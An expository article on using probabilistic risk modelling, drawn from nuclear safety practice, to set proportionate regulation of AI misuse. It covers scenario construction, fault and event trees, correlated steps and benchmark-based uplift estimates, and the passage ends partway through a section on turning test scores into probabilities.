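# Probabilistic risk modelling for the proportionate regulation of AI misuse

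## Risk, misuse and proportionate regulation

Probabilistic risk modelling is a way of estimating harm that has not happened yet or happens too rarely to measure from past cases. An analyst sets out the steps that could lead to the harm, estimates the probability of each step and the size of the damage, and calculates how much harm to expect and how bad the rare cases could be. Engineers developed the method for nuclear plants and spacecraft. Researchers are now adapting it to AI misuse, such as a criminal using an AI system to break into a company's computers or an attacker seeking its help with a biological weapon. A regulator could use these estimates to set a developer's duties in proportion to the harm its model might enable.

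Regulators mostly have evidence other than risk estimates. Developers test models for dangerous capabilities using tasks that resemble the work an attacker would have to do. Company policies tie safeguards to the scores, while some laws are based on the amount of computing power used in training. Two models can have the same score even though one developer keeps its model for its own staff and the other publishes its model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, so that anyone can download and run it. A rule based only on the score would give both developers the same duties. That seems wrong, but working out how wrong requires defining the risk and then estimating it.

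### What risk is

Risk analysts usually start from the definition of two nuclear-safety consultants, Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*. A risk analysis, on their account, answers three questions. What can happen? How likely is it? If it does happen, what are the consequences? Each line of the answer is a triplet: a scenario s, its probability p and its damage x. The risk is the whole set of them:

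R = {(sᵢ, pᵢ, xᵢ)}, for i = 1, 2, …, N

An AI misuse scenario consists of a kind of actor, the AI system, a target and a route. For example, a criminal gang might use a chatbot to write phishing emails that get it into a small firm's network. Here is an invented list for one AI system. At most one of these losses happens in any year, and in most years none does.

| Loss in the year | Probability | Probability × loss | Probability of a loss this large or larger |
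|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | 0.1 | $100,000 | 0.1101 |
| $100 million | 0.01 | $1 million | 0.0101 |
| $10 billion | 0.0001 | $1 million | 0.0001 |

Expected harm is the average harm per year, with each outcome weighted by its probability. Here it is $2.1 million, the sum of the third column. The tail is the rare outcome with very large harm. In this example it is the $10 billion loss, which happens once in 10,000 years on average but accounts for almost half of the expected harm. The last column adds the probabilities from the bottom row upwards to give the yearly probability of harm at least as large as each row's. The chance of losing $100 million or more in a year, for example, is about 1%. A graph of these probabilities is called an exceedance curve.

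Separating an AI system's contribution from harm that would have happened anyway requires an estimate of baseline risk, which is the risk of a scenario without the system. If gangs make 100 attempts a year against small firms, succeed in 5% of them and do $200,000 of damage each time, the baseline is $1 million a year. Uplift is the increase in attempts, success or damage that access to the system causes. Suppose that with the system the gangs make 150 attempts, succeed in 8% and do $250,000 of damage each time. Expected harm is then $3 million a year, $2 million more than the baseline because of uplift. The harm triples even though no single factor grows by more than 60%, because the factors multiply.

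Kaplan and Garrick preferred to describe risk as "probability and consequence", and took the whole curve relating the two to be the risk. They thought the common definition, probability times consequence, was misleading. A certain loss of $1 million every year and a one-in-a-thousand yearly chance of losing $1 billion have the same expected harm, but nobody would prepare for them in the same way. Paté-Cornell (2025) argues in *Quantitative Risk Analysis* that an average is not enough for a decision-maker who puts extra weight on the extremes. Analysts therefore have to keep rare outcomes in the calculation however small their probabilities look, and anyone who chooses to ignore one should say so. This matters most for biological misuse, where damage may follow a heavy-tailed distribution, in which a few huge events account for much of the total.

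The curve does not show how sure the analyst is of it. Kaplan and Garrick addressed this by distinguishing frequency from probability. A frequency is the outcome of repeated trials, such as the share of heads in 10,000 coin tosses, while a probability is a degree of belief. An analyst who does not know how often gangs succeed can assign probabilities to the possible frequencies, which produces a family of curves instead of one. The analyst might then report a best estimate that losses of $100 million or more occur once in 100 years, and 90% confidence that they occur no more than once in 20 years. Reports often express such uncertainty as a credible interval, the range that contains a quantity with a stated probability, given the model and the judgements behind it.

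### Hazard, capability and risk

A hazard is a source of danger. In Kaplan and Garrick's example, the ocean is the same hazard whether one crosses it in a rowboat or on the liner *Queen Elizabeth*, but the risk is great in the rowboat and small on the liner. In their notation, a hazard is a list of scenarios and damages without the probabilities. They also wrote risk as hazard divided by safeguards, which is more an illustration than a formula. It shows that safeguards can make a risk as small as one likes but never zero.

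For AI, capability needs its own category between hazard and risk. Capability is what a model can do when a competent tester asks it to. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, by Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), most of them at the research organisation SaferAI, argues that capabilities are sources of risk rather than risks themselves, and that a capability score is an input to a risk model. A score is not expressed in units of harm and gives no probability of harm. It also leaves out who wants to attack, which targets they pick and how the model's answer leads to damage. Even as a measure of capability it is rough, since performance on one benchmark usually reflects several abilities.

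The two models with the same score can pose very different risks. Suppose 200 employees can use the internal model and a million people download the other. Suppose also that one user in a million attempts a particular attack each year, 1% of attempts succeed, and each success does $1 billion of harm that would not otherwise have occurred. The internal model then adds $2,000 of expected harm a year, and the downloadable one adds $10 million. These figures are invented, and a real comparison would be messier because employees differ from the general public, thieves may steal the internal model's weights, and a developer can monitor or switch off a model it hosts but not a copy on a stranger's machine. In this example, though, the whole 5,000-fold difference comes from the release condition (how a developer makes its model available), which a test of the model alone cannot measure.

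Risk also depends on what the observer knows. Kaplan and Garrick give the example of a man who didn't know that people had put a rattlesnake in his mailbox. If asked, he would have said that reaching in for his post was not risky. Yet they also held that two rational people with the same evidence must arrive at the same risk. That condition is hard to meet for AI, because a developer may have months of usage logs while a regulator has only a test score. The two can disagree in good faith until the regulator sees the logs.

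### What proportionality asks for

Proportionate regulation means that duties grow with the probability and size of the harm, and cost no more than the risk warrants. (The legal test of proportionality that courts apply has more parts.) On the invented figures above, a safeguard that costs $5 million a year is not worth its cost for the internal model. For the downloadable model, it pays for itself if it prevents more than half of the expected harm.

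But that sum leaves out what people gain from the AI model. Kaplan and Garrick thought "what is the acceptable risk?" a badly posed question, because sensible people accept a risk only for the benefits that come with it. A small risk is unacceptable if someone could remove it cheaply, and a much larger one may be fine if it brings a large enough benefit. So a regulator has to compare the costs, benefits and risks of options such as public release, vetted access or a delay for better safeguards, and a risk model supplies only part of that information. The comparison should also include the benefit of downloadable weights, which let outside researchers study and adapt a model.

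A risk model cannot settle how much extra weight a catastrophe deserves. In 1967, the British nuclear expert F. R. Farmer drew a line limiting how probable an accident could be for each size of radioactive release. Wellock (2021), in *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, describes how Farmer bent the line to make the limit stricter for the largest accidents, because he believed that the public minded one big accident more than many small ones. A regulator who works from expected harm alone is also making a choice, which is to give catastrophes no extra weight.

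### How nuclear regulators came to use probabilities

Early reactor engineers assumed a fixed set of accidents, designed in generous margins and put several barriers between the fuel and the public. This approach, which regulators call deterministic, did not use explicit probabilities. In 1957, as Wellock recounts, Brookhaven National Laboratory estimated that a worst-case accident could kill 3,400 people and cause $7 billion of property damage. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which then both promoted and regulated nuclear power, polled experts and put the probability of such an accident at about one in a million per reactor per year, but admitted that nobody would ever know the exact figure.

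Attempts in the 1960s to estimate the probability of a major reactor accident went badly. One contractor, with very little operating data, concluded that such an accident was no more likely than once in 500 years of reactor operation, which would still allow two a year in a fleet of 1,000 reactors. Another estimate combined data with judgement and gave a range of 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻¹⁶, a spread of eight orders of magnitude. The regulatory staff concluded that the estimates were useless, and the AEC did not publish them. In 1966, however, reviewers realised that a molten core in the new, larger reactors might breach the containment building. The AEC could no longer argue that its barriers would hold in every case, so it needed numerical estimates to show that a severe accident was very improbable.

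In 1972 the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) turned to Norman Rasmussen, a professor of nuclear engineering at MIT. Rasmussen proposed to use fault trees, diagrams that trace a system's failure back to combinations of failures in its pumps, valves and power supplies. An analyst can then calculate the probability that the system will fail from the failure rates of its parts. Stephen Hanauer, an AEC adviser, wondered whether the agency should "dare undertake such a study till we really know how". The AEC went ahead with nearly 60 experts and several million dollars. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which had taken over the AEC's regulatory work, released the result, the *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), in October of that year. The press release, which the NRC (1979) quoted when it later changed its position, put the chance that a reactor accident would fatally injure a given person living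 near a plant at one in five billion per year.

Critics challenged the risk comparisons, the data and the calculations, and misgivings in Congress led the NRC to set up a review group under Harold Lewis of the University of California. The group could not determine whether the study's accident probabilities were too high or too low, but concluded that the error bounds were generally far too narrow. Data were sparse in many areas, and the study's team had been unable to quantify common-cause failures, in which a single event such as an electrical fire disables several safeguards that were supposed to be independent. The group also thought the Executive Summary made reactor risks look too low. Still, it judged fault trees and event trees, with adequate data, to be the best tools available.

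The NRC accepted these findings in January 1979. It withdrew its endorsement of the Executive Summary and said it did not consider the study's figure for the overall risk of a reactor accident reliable. Staff could still use the study's method to rank accident sequences and compare designs if they took the criticisms into account. They could not make the study's probabilities the principal basis for any regulatory decision, and could estimate absolute failure rates only with adequate data and either quantified uncertainties or a conservative analysis. This distinction is sensible because an error that affects both sides of a comparison tends to cancel out, but remains in an absolute figure.

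Ten weeks later a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The 1975 study had identified key weaknesses behind the accident, and in Wellock's account its credibility recovered. Both major investigations of the accident recommended wider use of probabilistic methods, according to the NRC's *Use of Probabilistic Risk Assessment Methods in Nuclear Regulatory Activities* (1995), the policy statement that finally made such use general. That statement came sixteen years after the partial rejection. In the meantime, the NRC adopted safety goals in 1986 and published an improved study of five plants in 1991. GAO (1986), Congress's auditor, cautioned the NRC against making risk estimates the sole or primary basis of its decisions. Consistent with that caution, the 1995 policy called for more use of probabilistic assessment, as far as methods and data allowed, as a complement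 to deterministic rules. Coyne (2024), in *An Overview of Current Risk-Informed Decision-Making Research Activities*, describes continuing NRC research to extend this work.

The 1995 policy is also an example of proportionality in practice. The NRC expected to use risk estimates to justify new requirements in some places and remove unnecessary conservatism in others. One commenter feared that this would lead to deregulation, and another feared that it would add a layer of rules. The safety goals gave guidance on when a plant's risk was low enough that regulators did not need to do more. For retrofits, analysts could compare the cost of an improvement with a criterion of $1,000 per person-rem, a unit of radiation dose summed over everyone exposed.

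### What carried over to AI

The definitions and the basic procedure moved to AI almost unchanged. Touzet and colleagues describe risk modelling as building scenarios that run from hazard to harm and estimating the likelihood and severity of each. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks the developers who sign it to do such modelling for systemic risks. But Touzet and colleagues found that most public attempts at risk estimation still stop at measuring capabilities, and that published scenarios tend to cover one domain and only part of the causal chain. They also found that all five older industries they examined, including nuclear power, aviation and finance, combine probabilistic estimates with deterministic requirements. Deterministic requirements are hard to write for AI because a model's inner workings come from training rather than from a human designer.

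Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, point out that an analyst can combine the failure rates of generators and transformers, but a neural network cannot be divided into components with their own failure rates. The network may also behave differently in a new setting or after an update. Misuse adds an attacker who, unlike a faulty component, looks for the weakest safeguard.

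Wisakanto and colleagues ask assessors for coarse bands, such as orders of magnitude, instead of exact probabilities. Bands reflect uncertainty more honestly, but multiplying them produces an even wider range. If the annual probability lies between one in 1,000 and one in 100, and the damage between $1 billion and $10 billion, expected harm lies anywhere from $1 million to $100 million a year. That range is too wide to show whether a safeguard that costs $10 million is worth the money.

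The operating record is missing too. Kaplan and Garrick proposed to put all the scenarios nobody had thought of into a category called "other", and to estimate its frequency with Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence. The evidence in this case is that nothing in the category has happened yet. How much that is worth depends on how long people have been watching. Suppose an analyst thinks it equally likely that some kind of disaster strikes once in 10 years on average or once in 1,000. If disasters strike independently at a constant rate, the probability of the higher frequency after T quiet years is

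e^(−0.1T) / (e^(−0.1T) + e^(−0.001T))

This probability falls from 50% to about 5% after 30 years without incident, but only to 43% after three. The record for highly capable AI systems is closer to three years than to 30, and much of it comes from weaker models than the ones regulators now have to judge.

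## Choosing scenarios and breaking them into steps

The record of AI misuse is too short for analysts to estimate the risk from past losses, so they have to build their estimates from scenarios. Goldstein and Sastry (2024), in *The PPOu Framework*, describe the possible malicious uses of a general-purpose AI system as almost endless. They suggest finding candidates by asking specialists in different fields, studying past misuse of related technologies, going through existing lists of risks, noting what worries policymakers and searching high-risk systems for weak points. They concede that, even with these methods, an assessor can only assess misuses that somebody has thought of.

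### Dividing the space by actor, target and route

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) makes the search for scenarios more orderly by combining lists of actors, targets and kinds of attack. For cyber attacks, the actors come from the research organisation RAND, which ranks operations in five classes, from hobbyist hackers to the top-priority operations of the most capable states. The targets are sectors of critical infrastructure, such as finance and health care, from official American and British lists. The kinds of attack come from a study of real attempts to use AI in cyber attacks. Together the lists give 560 combinations.

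Most of these scenarios need no model. Murray and colleagues drop the implausible ones (hobbyists rarely attack well-guarded military systems, for example) and favour those that have been common in past incidents. They then make sure the remaining scenarios cover the different ways AI could help an attacker: making each attack better, allowing more attacks in the same time, or making a new kind of attack possible. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) settled on nine scenarios for the companion study, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, after several rounds of revision with four cybersecurity experts.

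Biological misuse scenarios are harder to narrow down this way. Analysts can still combine kinds of actor, target and route, but past incidents are too few to show which combinations matter, so analysts have to rely almost entirely on plausibility and expert opinion. Biology also lacks a shared list of steps. Cyber analysts can use MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' tactics and techniques. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which draws on a workshop of 22 experts, found no equivalent for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats.

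Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, instead classifies risks along seven dimensions, such as whether the harm is intended and whether it comes from a model's competence or its failures. The aim is to find safeguards that suit a whole class of risks, but the classes can be too coarse. Chin puts chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear misuse among the risks whose consequences fall mainly on those directly involved, which seems wrong for an epidemic. Wisakanto and colleagues object to starting from the hazards that people already discuss. They ask assessors to go through an AI system's capabilities, its knowledge and what its setting allows it to do, and then to trace pathways both forwards from the system and backwards from possible harms. This should catch more risks, although Murray and colleagues warn that the number of scenarios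 could become overwhelming.

Whichever division analysts use, each scenario needs enough detail for them to quantify it. According to Touzet and colleagues, a well-formed scenario includes the initial hazard or threat, the conditions that must already hold, the events in causal order, the points where a barrier may hold or fail, and the final harm. "Terrorists use AI to make a weapon" includes almost none of this. A usable biological scenario would specify the kind of actor, the kind of access to the AI system, the stages at which the actor could fail or get caught, and the number of deaths if the actor succeeded.

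### What omitted scenarios do to the total

Nine scenarios might account for most of the harm from AI-assisted cyber attacks or only a small part of it. Jackson and colleagues note that there is no objective criterion for deciding when a set is large enough. Since the harm from a scenario cannot be negative, leaving one out can only lower the estimated total. Many current methods may therefore produce lower bounds on the risk.

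A lower bound can show that a risk is too high, but it can't show that the risk is low enough. Suppose a regulator sets a limit of $10 million of expected harm a year. If the modelled scenarios add up to $12 million and the inputs are right, the full total is over the limit. If they add up to $3 million, the regulator can't tell whether the full total is under the limit, because the omitted scenarios could add $1 million or $50 million. The regulator can still use the incomplete estimate to compare how much harm two safeguards would remove from the modelled scenarios.

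The total can also be too high. If one scenario covers ransomware against hospitals and another covers ransomware by organised gangs, an attack by a gang on a hospital belongs to both, and the analyst counts it twice. Modelled uplift can be too high even without overlap. An AI system might draw gangs away from a kind of fraud that is not in the model and into ransomware that is. The modelled uplift would then exceed the true increase in harm, because the calculation leaves out the fall in fraud. So if the scenarios do not overlap, the model gives a secure lower bound on total harm, but a less secure one on the difference that AI makes.

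Analysts can try to correct for omissions by scaling up their estimates. For setting risk thresholds, Murray and colleagues propose working out how the modelled scenario relates to the broader category it represents. If ransomware against small firms causes 10% of the harm in its category, the analyst multiplies the estimate by 10; if it causes 5%, by 20. The result is no longer a lower bound, and it is only as accurate as the guess about the share.

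Murray and colleagues acknowledge that their selection favoured attacks with precedents. Experts had suggested more novel combinations, such as an AI agent attacking autonomous vehicles with AI worms. The team thought leaving these out might be justified because its estimates covered only the 12 months from December 2025, when novel attacks would probably make up a small part of the risk. That is reasonable for ordinary cybercrime, but it would be a poor reason to leave out a biological attack, since the biological attacks that worry people most have hardly any precedents.

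### Attempts, success and harm

For each scenario, the analyst needs three quantities: the number of attempts a year, N, the probability that an attempt succeeds, P, and the average harm per success, h. Expected harm is their product. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, add up the differences between the products with and without AI:

expected harm in scenario j = Nⱼ × Pⱼ × hⱼ

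harm added by AI = Σⱼ (Nⱼ′ × Pⱼ′ × hⱼ′ − Nⱼ × Pⱼ × hⱼ)

The primes mark the values with AI, and the sum runs over all modelled scenarios. In the earlier example of gangs attacking small firms, AI raised all three quantities and added $2 million a year in harm. The rise in the number of attempts alone would have added $500,000, the rise in success alone $600,000, and the rise in damage alone $250,000, which together make $1.35 million. The remaining $650,000 exists only because the changes happened together, so there is no single correct way to divide it among them.

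Leaving out a factor can therefore lower the estimated uplift by more than that factor would add on its own. In their main cyber calculation, Anterola and colleagues let AI raise the number of attacks and, for less capable attackers, the probability of success, but they hold the harm per successful attack fixed. In the example of the gangs, fixing the damage at its level without AI would reduce the estimated uplift from $2 million to $1.4 million.

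Murray and colleagues split attempts further, into the number of actors and the number of attempts each makes in a year. AI can increase the first by drawing in new attackers and the second by letting existing attackers work faster. If 50 gangs each attack twice a year, attempts could rise from 100 to 150 because 25 more gangs join or because each existing gang attacks three times. The expected harm is the same in both cases, but vetting new customers would do more to prevent the first increase than the second.

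The formula also works when attempts are rare. Suppose, in an invented biological scenario, that there is one attempt every 50 years, each attempt has a 1% chance of success, and each success kills a million people. On average, one attempt would succeed every 5,000 years, and expected harm would be 200 deaths a year. Since almost every year would have no deaths, the analyst also needs the exceedance curve.

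### Steps that must all succeed, and alternative routes

Most of the detail in a scenario goes into P. Murray and colleagues begin with the harmful event and work backwards to the events it requires. When every step must succeed, the analyst multiplies their probabilities:

P = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₖ

Each p is the conditional probability that an attacker passes that step, given that they have passed all the earlier ones. Engineers call this structure, in which the attacker must pass every step, an AND gate.

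Suppose an attacker's plan has three steps, with success probabilities of 50%, 20% and 1%. The whole plan succeeds 0.1% of the time. An AI system that raises the 50% step to 100% only doubles this, to 0.2%, while one that raises the 1% step to 10% multiplies it by ten, to 1%. The plan's chance of success rises by the same ratio as the step's. A model could therefore do very well on a test but add little risk, if the test covers something attackers can already do. Even if AI made the two easier steps certain, the plan would still succeed only 1% of the time without help on the hardest one. The added risk therefore depends heavily on which barriers to biological misuse AI lowers.

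An attacker may also have several routes past the same step. A burglar into a network, for instance, might trick an employee or exploit a flaw in the software. If any one route is enough, the attacker fails only when all of them fail:

P = 1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₘ)

This is an OR gate. If three independent routes each have a 10% chance of working, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.9³, or 27.1%. Adding the three chances would give 30%, which is too high because it overcounts the cases in which more than one route would work.

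The formula assumes that the attacker can try all three routes. Murray and colleagues use a separate gate, called CHOICE, for routes that exclude one another. A thief who has stolen data might send it out over a hidden network channel or have an insider smuggle it out, but trying one could expose the other. If the attacker can try only one of the three routes, each with a 10% chance of success, the overall chance stays at 10%, so the choice of gate changes the result by a factor of almost three. An AI system that made attempts easy and quiet enough for the attacker to try every route would therefore provide uplift, raising the chance of success from 10% to 27.1%, even if it improved none of the routes.

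Leaving routes out of a scenario lowers its estimated chance of success, just as leaving out scenarios lowers the total. Analysts can allow for this with a "leak" term, an extra route that stands for all the unlisted ones. A leak of 5% would raise the 27.1% to 30.7%. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that the term is important but set it to zero for simplicity, which is another reason to expect their estimates of success to be too low.

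Overlapping routes cause an error in the other direction. Suppose two routes begin with the same step, which has a 10% chance of success, and each then has a different second step with a 50% chance. Each route succeeds 5% of the time, so the OR formula gives 9.75%. The correct figure is 7.5%, which is the 10% chance of passing the shared step times the 75% chance that at least one of the second steps works. The analyst has to calculate the shared step only once, as Murray and colleagues do.

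Repeated attempts are rarely independent, even though they resemble alternative routes. Touzet and colleagues point out that attackers use what they learned from the first hundred failures in the next attempt. Ten independent attempts, each with a 1% chance of success, give a 9.6% chance of at least one success. If the attacker learns enough from each failure to raise the next attempt's chance by one percentage point, the overall chance is about 43%.

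### When steps share a cause

When an analyst multiplies the probabilities of the steps together, the worst errors tend to come from factors that affect several steps at once, most obviously the attacker's general skill. Suppose half of all attackers are skilled and pass each of three steps 90% of the time, while the other half are novices who pass each step 10% of the time. On average, attackers pass each step 50% of the time, so an analyst might multiply the three 50% probabilities and get 12.5%. But the skilled attackers pass all three steps 72.9% of the time and the novices 0.1%, so the true average is 36.5%, almost three times the analyst's figure.

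The error lies in the probabilities the analyst used, not in multiplying them. Of the attackers who pass the first step, 90% are skilled, so this group passes the second step 82% of the time, not 50%. Those who also pass the second step are even more likely to be skilled, and 89% of them pass the third. Multiplying 50%, 82% and 89% gives the right answer. An expert asked "how likely is an attacker to pass step three?" may well picture an ordinary attacker, when the question is about one who has already passed two steps.

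The error grows as skilled attackers become rarer. Suppose only one attacker in 100 is an expert who passes each step 90% of the time, while everyone else passes each step 1% of the time. The average pass rate is 1.89% per step, and cubing it gives about seven in a million for all three steps. The true figure is about 7,300 in a million, over 1,000 times higher, and nearly all of it comes from the experts. This example is invented, but it resembles the worry about biological misuse that a very few capable people could matter more than many incapable ones.

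The same mistake overstates the risk when there are alternative routes. If people in the first example had three routes instead of three steps, treating the routes as independent, each with a 50% chance of success, would give an 87.5% chance that at least one works. The correct figure is 63.5%, because a novice who fails on one route will probably fail on the others.

Dividing scenarios by actor removes part of the problem, because the analyst no longer averages hobbyists and states together. Murray and colleagues also ask for the probability of each step given that the earlier steps succeeded. Anterola and colleagues define their probabilities the same way, but admit that they neglect correlation between stages and do not adjust the probabilities for the attacker's level.

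The AI system is another shared cause. Jackson and colleagues expect a model that is good at creating malware to also be good at evading detection. If analysts underestimate the model, they will probably underestimate it at every step. The number of attempts and the success rate can also be correlated, because people are more likely to try an attack that works. Suppose an analyst thinks an attack is equally likely to be easy, with 200 attempts a year and a 10% success rate, or hard, with 20 attempts and a 1% rate. The average number of successes is 10.1 a year, but multiplying the average number of attempts by the average success rate gives only about six. Murray and colleagues say that their method does not currently measure this correlation.

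### Trees, bow-ties and networks

Analysts can draw these structures in several ways, and each drawing makes some relationships easy to represent and others hard.

| Method | How it works | What it represents well | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fault tree | Works back from one harmful event through AND and OR gates | Combinations of events that are enough to cause the harm | Shared causes and feedback |
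| Event tree | Works forward from one initial event, branching at each success or failure | The order of events and a range of outcomes | The number of branches, and the causes behind each one |
| Bow-tie diagram | Joins a fault tree and an event tree at a central event | Barriers before and after the event | The same dependence problems as the trees |
| Bayesian network | Links events by arrows and gives each a probability for every state of the events that influence it | Shared causes and new evidence | Feedback, and the number of probabilities |

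Fault trees are particularly good at showing where a defence would help. In a simple intrusion, the attacker must get into the network, either by tricking an employee or by exploiting a software flaw, and then run malicious code. Engineers call the smallest combinations of events that produce the harm minimal cut sets. Here there are two, the first combining trickery with running the code and the second combining the software flaw with running the code. A defence that stops the code from running blocks both, while better training for employees blocks only the first.

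An event tree suits questions about how severe the consequences of an event could be. Touzet and colleagues give the example of a company that releases a model capable of convincing phishing. The tree branches on whether someone adapts the model for attacks, whether existing defences detect the attacks, and whether the attackers get into critical infrastructure. The outcomes range from minor disruption to a widespread power failure. Analysts often use an event tree for the sequence and a fault tree to estimate the probability at each branch. A bow-tie diagram shows causes and consequences together, which helps a regulator compare a safeguard that prevents an event with one that limits the damage afterwards.

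Wisakanto and colleagues' objection to dividing up a neural network has less force for misuse, because the tree divides up the attacker's task rather than the network. Their concern that a capable system might find a path missing from every diagram still applies.

In a Bayesian network, the analyst can model the example of the skilled attackers by adding an event for skill, with arrows to all three steps. If investigators then see an attacker pass the first step, the network raises the probability that the attacker is skilled from 50% to 90% and updates the later steps to match. The network needs seven probabilities, one for the share of skilled attackers and two for each step, whereas three separate steps need only three. The number can grow quickly, because an event with ten yes-or-no influences needs 1,024 probabilities, one for each combination. An OR gate needs only ten, but the analyst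 has to assume that each influence acts independently.

Touzet and colleagues suggest using copulas when analysts know that two quantities move together but not why. Copulas are functions that join separate probability distributions and control how strongly they depend on each other. They are flexible, but choosing the right one is difficult, and few reviewers could check the choice. Murray and colleagues left copulas out of their cyber models and used a Bayesian network containing pieces of fault and event trees, a sensible compromise that keeps most of the diagram readable.

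None of these methods easily represents an attacker who adapts to defences. A standard Bayesian network cannot contain loops, so it cannot show attackers and defenders repeatedly changing tactics in response to each other. Analysts could add a copy of each event for every time period, or simulate attackers and defenders as interacting agents, but both approaches require many more assumptions. They could instead keep a static model and update it often, but workshop participants doubted that the field had the resources to do this. The participants also reached no consensus on which method suits which kind of AI risk.

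### How much detail to include

Breaking a scenario into smaller steps makes each question easier to answer. An expert may struggle to say whether a group would succeed, but have a good idea of how often attackers get past a particular kind of defence. Murray and colleagues add that small steps are easier to match with individual tests of AI systems, and that they show where a safeguard or further research would do the most good.

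But splitting a step can lose information. An expert who judges a whole step draws on everything they know about it, including methods no one has written down. Once the analyst divides the step into particular actions, the estimate covers only those actions. Experts may also picture different methods when they answer, so that their combined estimates describe an attack no real attacker would carry out.

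Small errors also build up. If an expert overestimates the probability of every step by a relative 10%, the estimated chance of success is 33% too high with three steps and 2.6 times the correct value with ten. Including steps that the attacker does not need makes the estimate too low. Three such steps at 80% each cut it roughly in half. Murray and colleagues therefore leave out steps that would merely help the attacker, and steps whose ways of failing they have already counted. They also stop splitting a stage into steps when data exist on how often the whole stage succeeds but not on how it succeeds.

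Possible correlations between inputs are another reason to keep the list short. With n inputs, n(n − 1)/2 pairs might be correlated, which is ten pairs for five inputs and 45 for ten. Jackson and colleagues report that most current models assume independence, usually without justification. Modelling the correlations does not always help, because each one must also be guessed, and the uncertainty in these guesses can outweigh the gain. Some workshop participants feared that a detailed model built on poor data would look more accurate without being so.

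For biological misuse, where data are scarcest, this favours a simple model with a few kinds of actor, a few stages, and a separate estimate for any stage that AI might improve by a large ratio. A reviewer can then change one number and see how the result changes. But a broad stage may hide the task that AI helps with most, so the analyst should split that stage even if the others stay whole.

Participants in the workshop increasingly agreed that the field would need several models, partly because different decisions require different models. Checking whether a risk has crossed a limit requires care near that limit, while choosing between safeguards requires an accurate account of how each one works. Two models might give different estimates of the total harm and still rank the safeguards in the same order, which gives a regulator some reason to trust the ranking. This agreement is weaker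 evidence when the models share an assumption. If both multiply population averages in the example with one expert in 100, their estimates will be close to each other and both too low by a factor of 1,000.

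## Estimating the inputs and combining them

Murray and colleagues set out six steps for getting from a broad risk to an estimate of harm. Analysts first choose scenarios and break each one into quantities that an expert can estimate. They then estimate what each quantity would be without AI, pick tests that measure the relevant AI abilities, ask experts how each quantity would change as test scores rise, and combine the answers into a distribution of yearly harm. Murray and colleagues think the method also suits biological misuse, but they have tested it in depth only on cyber attacks.

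### The baseline

Analysts start from base rates, the past frequencies of an event, and adjust them using case studies, incident reports and specialist advice. In their companion cyber study, Murray and colleagues define the baseline as a world where attackers have no AI or only systems too weak to solve even the easiest test task in the model. Most of their statistics come from the two or three years before attackers widely adopted AI.

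Even for cybercrime, the records are poor. An analyst needs data on failures as well as successes to know how often a step succeeds, but attackers publish little about their failures, and victims often keep quiet to protect their reputations. Attacks that nobody detects leave no record at all. The baseline will also get harder to observe. Jackson and colleagues warn that once AI is a routine part of attackers' work, researchers may have to recruit people and run experiments to estimate uplift.

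For biological attacks, the historical record mostly limits how high the baseline can be. If there have been no attacks of some kind in 30 years, and such attacks occur independently at a constant rate, an analyst can rule out a frequency above about 10% a year with 95% confidence. But 30 years without an attack are almost as likely at a frequency of 1% a year as at 0.01%, so the analyst has to choose between those two figures on other grounds.

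Murray and colleagues ran a small test of whether expert review catches bad baseline numbers. They gave a cybersecurity specialist 12 probabilities for a ransomware scenario, after changing three of them and rewriting the reasons to match. He objected to all three. They had raised one estimate from 50% to 85%, and he suggested about 60%. The result is encouraging, but the test involved only one reviewer and three large changes, and the team had warned him that some of the numbers might be false.

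### Key risk indicators

Uplift is harder to estimate than the baseline, because hardly anyone has counted how often an attack succeeded with AI that would have failed without it. Analysts instead use key risk indicators, which are measurable quantities that provide indirect evidence. These can come from benchmarks, hands-on testing that tries to draw harmful behaviour out of a model, experiments that compare people working with and without AI, or reports of real incidents. Murray and colleagues regard the experiments and hands-on testing as the most comprehensive evidence, but both are expensive and their results apply to only one AI model, so they soon go out of date. Incident reports are still too scarce, so analysts are left with benchmarks, which are cheap and allow comparisons between models.

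Murray and colleagues apply three main tests to a benchmark:

- It must not be saturated. If the best models already score close to the maximum, the benchmark can't distinguish a strong model from a stronger one.
- Other researchers must have accepted it as a sound measure. The team judges this by citations and by whether influential leaderboards include it, which is rather weak evidence, since a popular benchmark can still contain faulty tasks.
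- It must be relevant to the risk. Its tasks should resemble what the attacker has to do in the scenario, and specialists check this independently.

For convenience, the team also wants fixed scoring rather than scoring by another AI system, a modest number of realistic tasks rather than thousands of multiple-choice questions, and tasks that analysts can rank by difficulty.

Few benchmarks are suitable, and the cyber team used only two of the roughly two dozen it considered. Cybench is a set of 40 puzzles from hacking competitions, and BountyBench uses 40 real software flaws from programmes that pay people to find them. Neither covers social engineering, the manipulation of people, so the experts had to extrapolate from technical skill for those steps. A benchmark can also stop being useful soon after analysts choose it. GPT-4o solved 12.5% of the Cybench tasks in May 2024, and by October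 2025 the team was using a best score of 55%. Once models score close to the maximum, the risk estimate stops rising even if they keep improving.

Ranking the tasks by difficulty also takes some judgement. Cybench records the fastest human team's time on each task, but a task can be slow because it is tedious rather than hard. BountyBench has no reliable measure of difficulty, so the researchers had a language model rank the tasks in four different ways, combined the rankings, and asked a specialist to check part of the result.

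### From a test score to a probability

To connect a benchmark to a step, the analyst asks experts to suppose that a given task is the hardest an AI system can solve. This means that the system succeeds more than nine times in ten on that task and on all easier ones, and usually fails on harder ones. The experts then estimate how likely a particular kind of attacker, with full access to that system, is to pass the step. They should consider what else such a system could do, not only the skills used in the task.

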